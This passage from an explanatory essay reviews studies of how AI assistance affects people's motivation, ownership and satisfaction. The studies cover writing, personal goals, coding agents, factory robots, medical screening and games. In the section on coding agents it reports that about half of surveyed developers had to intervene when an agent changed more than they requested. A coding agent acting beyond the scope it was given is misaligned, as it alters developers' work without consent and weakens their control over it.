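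That contrast can't explain why people were less motivated during the assisted work itself, as *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found in creative work. People rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.08 for AI-assisted work and 4.93 for work they did alone, a difference of half a standard deviation. Extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards such as pay, fell less than half as much.

It's also unclear whether a human co-worker would have the same effect. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025) is a registered experiment in which people design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another participant, but it is due to run until January 2029.

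### What happened two weeks later

Short experiments may also mismeasure performance. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026), 470 people either wrote their own personal goals or received goals that a language model wrote from their reflections. The model's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher on a standard checklist for specific and measurable goals, but people felt less ownership of them (by 1.38 standard deviations) and less commitment to them (by 1.19).

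The goals people wrote themselves scored lower on the quality checklist, but after two weeks 72.8% of these people had acted on at least two of their goals, compared with 46.6% of the others. Wanting to contribute can therefore lead to a better result even when it lowers the initial score.

Chi's statistical analysis attributes the difference to ownership. But the experiment did not vary ownership separately from who wrote the goals, so another difference between the goals could be responsible. For example, people may have set themselves easier ones. Personal goals are also an unusual kind of work, because nobody else can carry them out.

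### Who has the ideas

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) describes an experiment that varied how writers divided the work with the same AI. The researchers had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone, then another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements. Some only approved or rejected what the AI produced. Others came up with the idea and outline, then left the drafting and editing to the AI. The rest worked with the AI from start to finish.

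The three arrangements took about the same time. From the first day to the second, the change in story quality was 0.43 points worse on a seven-point scale for students who only approved than for those who collaborated throughout (p = 0.007). It was 0.27 points worse than for students who did the planning, but that difference was not significant. Students who only approved were also less satisfied on the second day and expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story".

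In Hosanagar and Ahn's study, the arrangement that people liked least also produced the worst stories, so a designer would not have to choose between satisfaction and quality. But Hosanagar and Ahn told the students who only approved not to offer any ideas, which is stricter than most real work. The evidence on satisfaction is also weaker than the second-day ratings suggest. These students' ratings of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 to 4.31, but the fall was not significantly larger than the changes in the other groups.

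Control over decisions may not be enough to make people feel that the work is theirs. In a 15-minute professional task, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) found that AI improved people's preparation and left their sense of control over decisions about the same, but every AI arrangement reduced their sense of ownership. People at work can therefore have role autonomy without feeling that they contributed, as can someone in a kitchen who chooses freely between two useless jobs.

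The loss of ownership isn't inevitable, though. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a study of 486 people, reflective conversations that people led themselves improved their ideas and preserved their sense of ownership.

Pay doesn't seem to remove the issue either. *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* reports that people who did paid copywriting with AI felt they had put in less effort, and felt less ownership of the result and less sense that they had earned the money. The study did not detect any change in how they spent the money, but the payment was small and fixed. Nobody had to choose between a higher wage and a larger part in the work, a choice that would show how much ownership is worth to them.

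### A year with a coding agent

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, much longer than a short game lasts. The agents write software, run commands and change files over many steps. Most developers said that agents reduced their workload (83%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%).

Of the 198 people who answered both questions, 49 said that agents had made coding more enjoyable *and* reduced their satisfaction with the work. These answers are compatible, since someone can enjoy seeing a program come together quickly and still take less pride in it. Researchers couldn't detect this difference by asking only whether people like their AI partner.

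Almost half of the developers (46%) also worried about having to answer for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The stakes are higher than in Overcooked, where a player who can't follow the agent's plan might lose a soup, because a developer might have to explain a failure months later.

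Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 programmers to rate the same experiences with and without AI. On a five-point scale, control over design fell from 4.54 without AI to 3.38 with it, and deep focus fell from 4.25 to 3.02. Across all 26 items, the average gap was 0.64 points for people with at least five years' experience and 0.10 for the rest. Experienced programmers may have had more control to lose, or they may remember the old way too fondly. The less experienced group had only 14 people, and everyone compared the two ways of working partly from memory.

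People can still enjoy their work when they give up some control. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6. But they preferred to lead the work rather than delegate it completely.

None of these three surveys measured output, and developers' impressions are a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it. Conversely, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that studies explicitly about productivity seldom include satisfaction or well-being.

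### Fast code that people don't understand

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured both output and preference. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They compared an agent that edited the student's code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

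Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features without the agent, most of the agent's advantage disappeared. Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use, even though they knew they understood less.

This is good evidence that score and convenience can outweigh understanding. But the students were earning extra course credit, and nobody would have to maintain the game. People who had to repair the code for a year might choose differently. The experiment also measured understanding rather than ownership, and a student could feel proud of code they couldn't explain.

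### Is a coding agent a teammate?

A coding agent is more like a teammate than an email-drafting chatbot is, because it works on the same files as the person and can do things they didn't expect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. This resembles the target game, where the Ignorant agent went after targets the person had already chosen.

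But in the coding studies, the developer sets the goal, can stop the agent and usually decides whether to keep the result. In Overcooked, the person and the agent act at the same time, and neither is in charge. These studies are therefore mostly useful for understanding how people direct a partner, predict its actions and feel that the result is their own. We can learn little from them about whether people want an equal share of the work, and even less from the writing experiments, because the AI in those was mostly a tool.

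Developers seem to want performance first, but not only performance. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give an agent more freedom. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo its mistakes. Developers might want all of these only to prevent bad code, so the answers don't show that they value predictability for its own sake.

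Giving agents the same amount of freedom probably wouldn't suit every developer. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1%. An agent that learned each developer's preferences would suit developers better than one with a fixed rule for each activity.

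### Robots and the people who set the pace

Many factory robots resemble teammates less than coding agents do. Cherubini, Navarro and colleagues (2023) note in *Interdisciplinary evaluation of a robot physically collaborating with workers* that most collaborative robots only share a workspace with people or work with them without contact. A worker may therefore care less about how polite the robot is than about how fast it makes them work.

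van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, tested this with 20 people on an industrial assembly task. The person led the work in one condition, and the robot led it at a fast or a slow pace in the other two. An editorial, *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, summarises the result: people with more autonomy felt less workload, and changing the robot's pace could also reduce the demands on them.

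People worked with a robot in all three conditions, so the robot's presence alone can't explain the differences. Those differences came from who led and how fast the work went, which managers and engineers usually decide. Gombolay and colleagues' participants may have accepted a robot's assignments partly because the robot didn't set their pace.

In a real factory, these causes are harder to separate because managers may install a robot and raise production targets in the same month. Suppose workers rate their workload at 50 out of 100 before the change and 65 afterwards. If ratings on a similar production line with the higher targets but no robot rose from 50 to 63, the targets account for 13 of the 15 points. Without that comparison, researchers would attribute all 15 points to the robot.

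A good job also depends on more than workload. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes research in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. But an employer decides who takes part and who is accountable, so an engineer can't provide those conditions by changing only how the AI behaves. The assembly experiment can't show whether those conditions matter over a career, because it compared ways of working with a robot and didn't compare the same workers before they had a robot and a year later.

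### When a patient pays for the lost points

A player who gives up a soup for a fairer share of the work bears the loss themselves, but in a workplace the loss may fall on someone else. The same editorial describes an inspection experiment in which people who searched for defects with a robot partner found fewer, on average, than people who searched alone. A missed defect harms whoever buys the part, even if the inspector enjoyed working with the robot.

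The case for putting the score first is strongest when the people harmed by a lower score have no say in the decision. Suppose a doctor and an AI look for tumours on scans. The team misses 10 tumours in every 1,000 if the AI does most of the reading, and 12 if they share the work, which the doctor prefers. The doctor's preference can't justify the two extra misses, because the doctor gets the benefit while the patients bear the harm. An agent that learned the doctor's wishes perfectly and gave them enough weight would wrongly choose to share the work.

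However, the score that matters to patients isn't just today's. Suppose the AI can't read some unusual scans, so the doctor must read them alone. A doctor who has stayed in practice misses 30 tumours in 1,000 on these scans, and one who has lost the habit misses 60. If a fraction p of the tumours are on unusual scans, the misses per 1,000 are:

AI does most of the reading: 10(1 − p) + 60p

Doctor and AI share the work: 12(1 − p) + 30p

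Sharing the work is better for patients when p is above 1/16, or about 6%, so in that case the doctor's wish to contribute also serves them. These numbers are invented, and no experiment described so far measures them for doctors. But the students who couldn't explain their own code show that a person can produce good work with an agent without being ready to take over.

A hospital could therefore set a minimum standard for patients' results over several years, then let staff choose among the arrangements that meet it. It might still accept slightly worse results now to give staff practice, as hospitals do when they let trainees treat patients. The justification would be better care for later patients, not the trainees' enjoyment.

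The game experiments don't show how large a loss hospital staff would accept, or how staff would feel about causing one. None of the experiments in which people rated or chose an AI partner put an outsider's health at risk, and none followed the same pair through months of work.

### When the game is the point

In a leisure game, the score matters only because the players care about it. If a player would rather have an exciting match than a slightly better chance of winning, an agent that always puts winning first is not doing its job. The Honor of Kings agent that helped players reach their personal goals is therefore a reasonable design, even if its teams win a little less often. However, the preferences of other human teammates matter too, and they might want to win.

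Even in games, enjoyment during the match isn't always what the player wants most. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which students trained at a game and could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. The help reduced their learning, and the difference remained weeks after training ended. Students knew that relying on the AI was bad for them, but they still asked for help in difficult positions.

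An agent that learned only from those clicks would keep offering help. It would do better to ask before the game whether the player wants to improve and, if so, to wait a while before giving the answer when they get stuck. It can give the answer right away to someone who just wants to relax after work.
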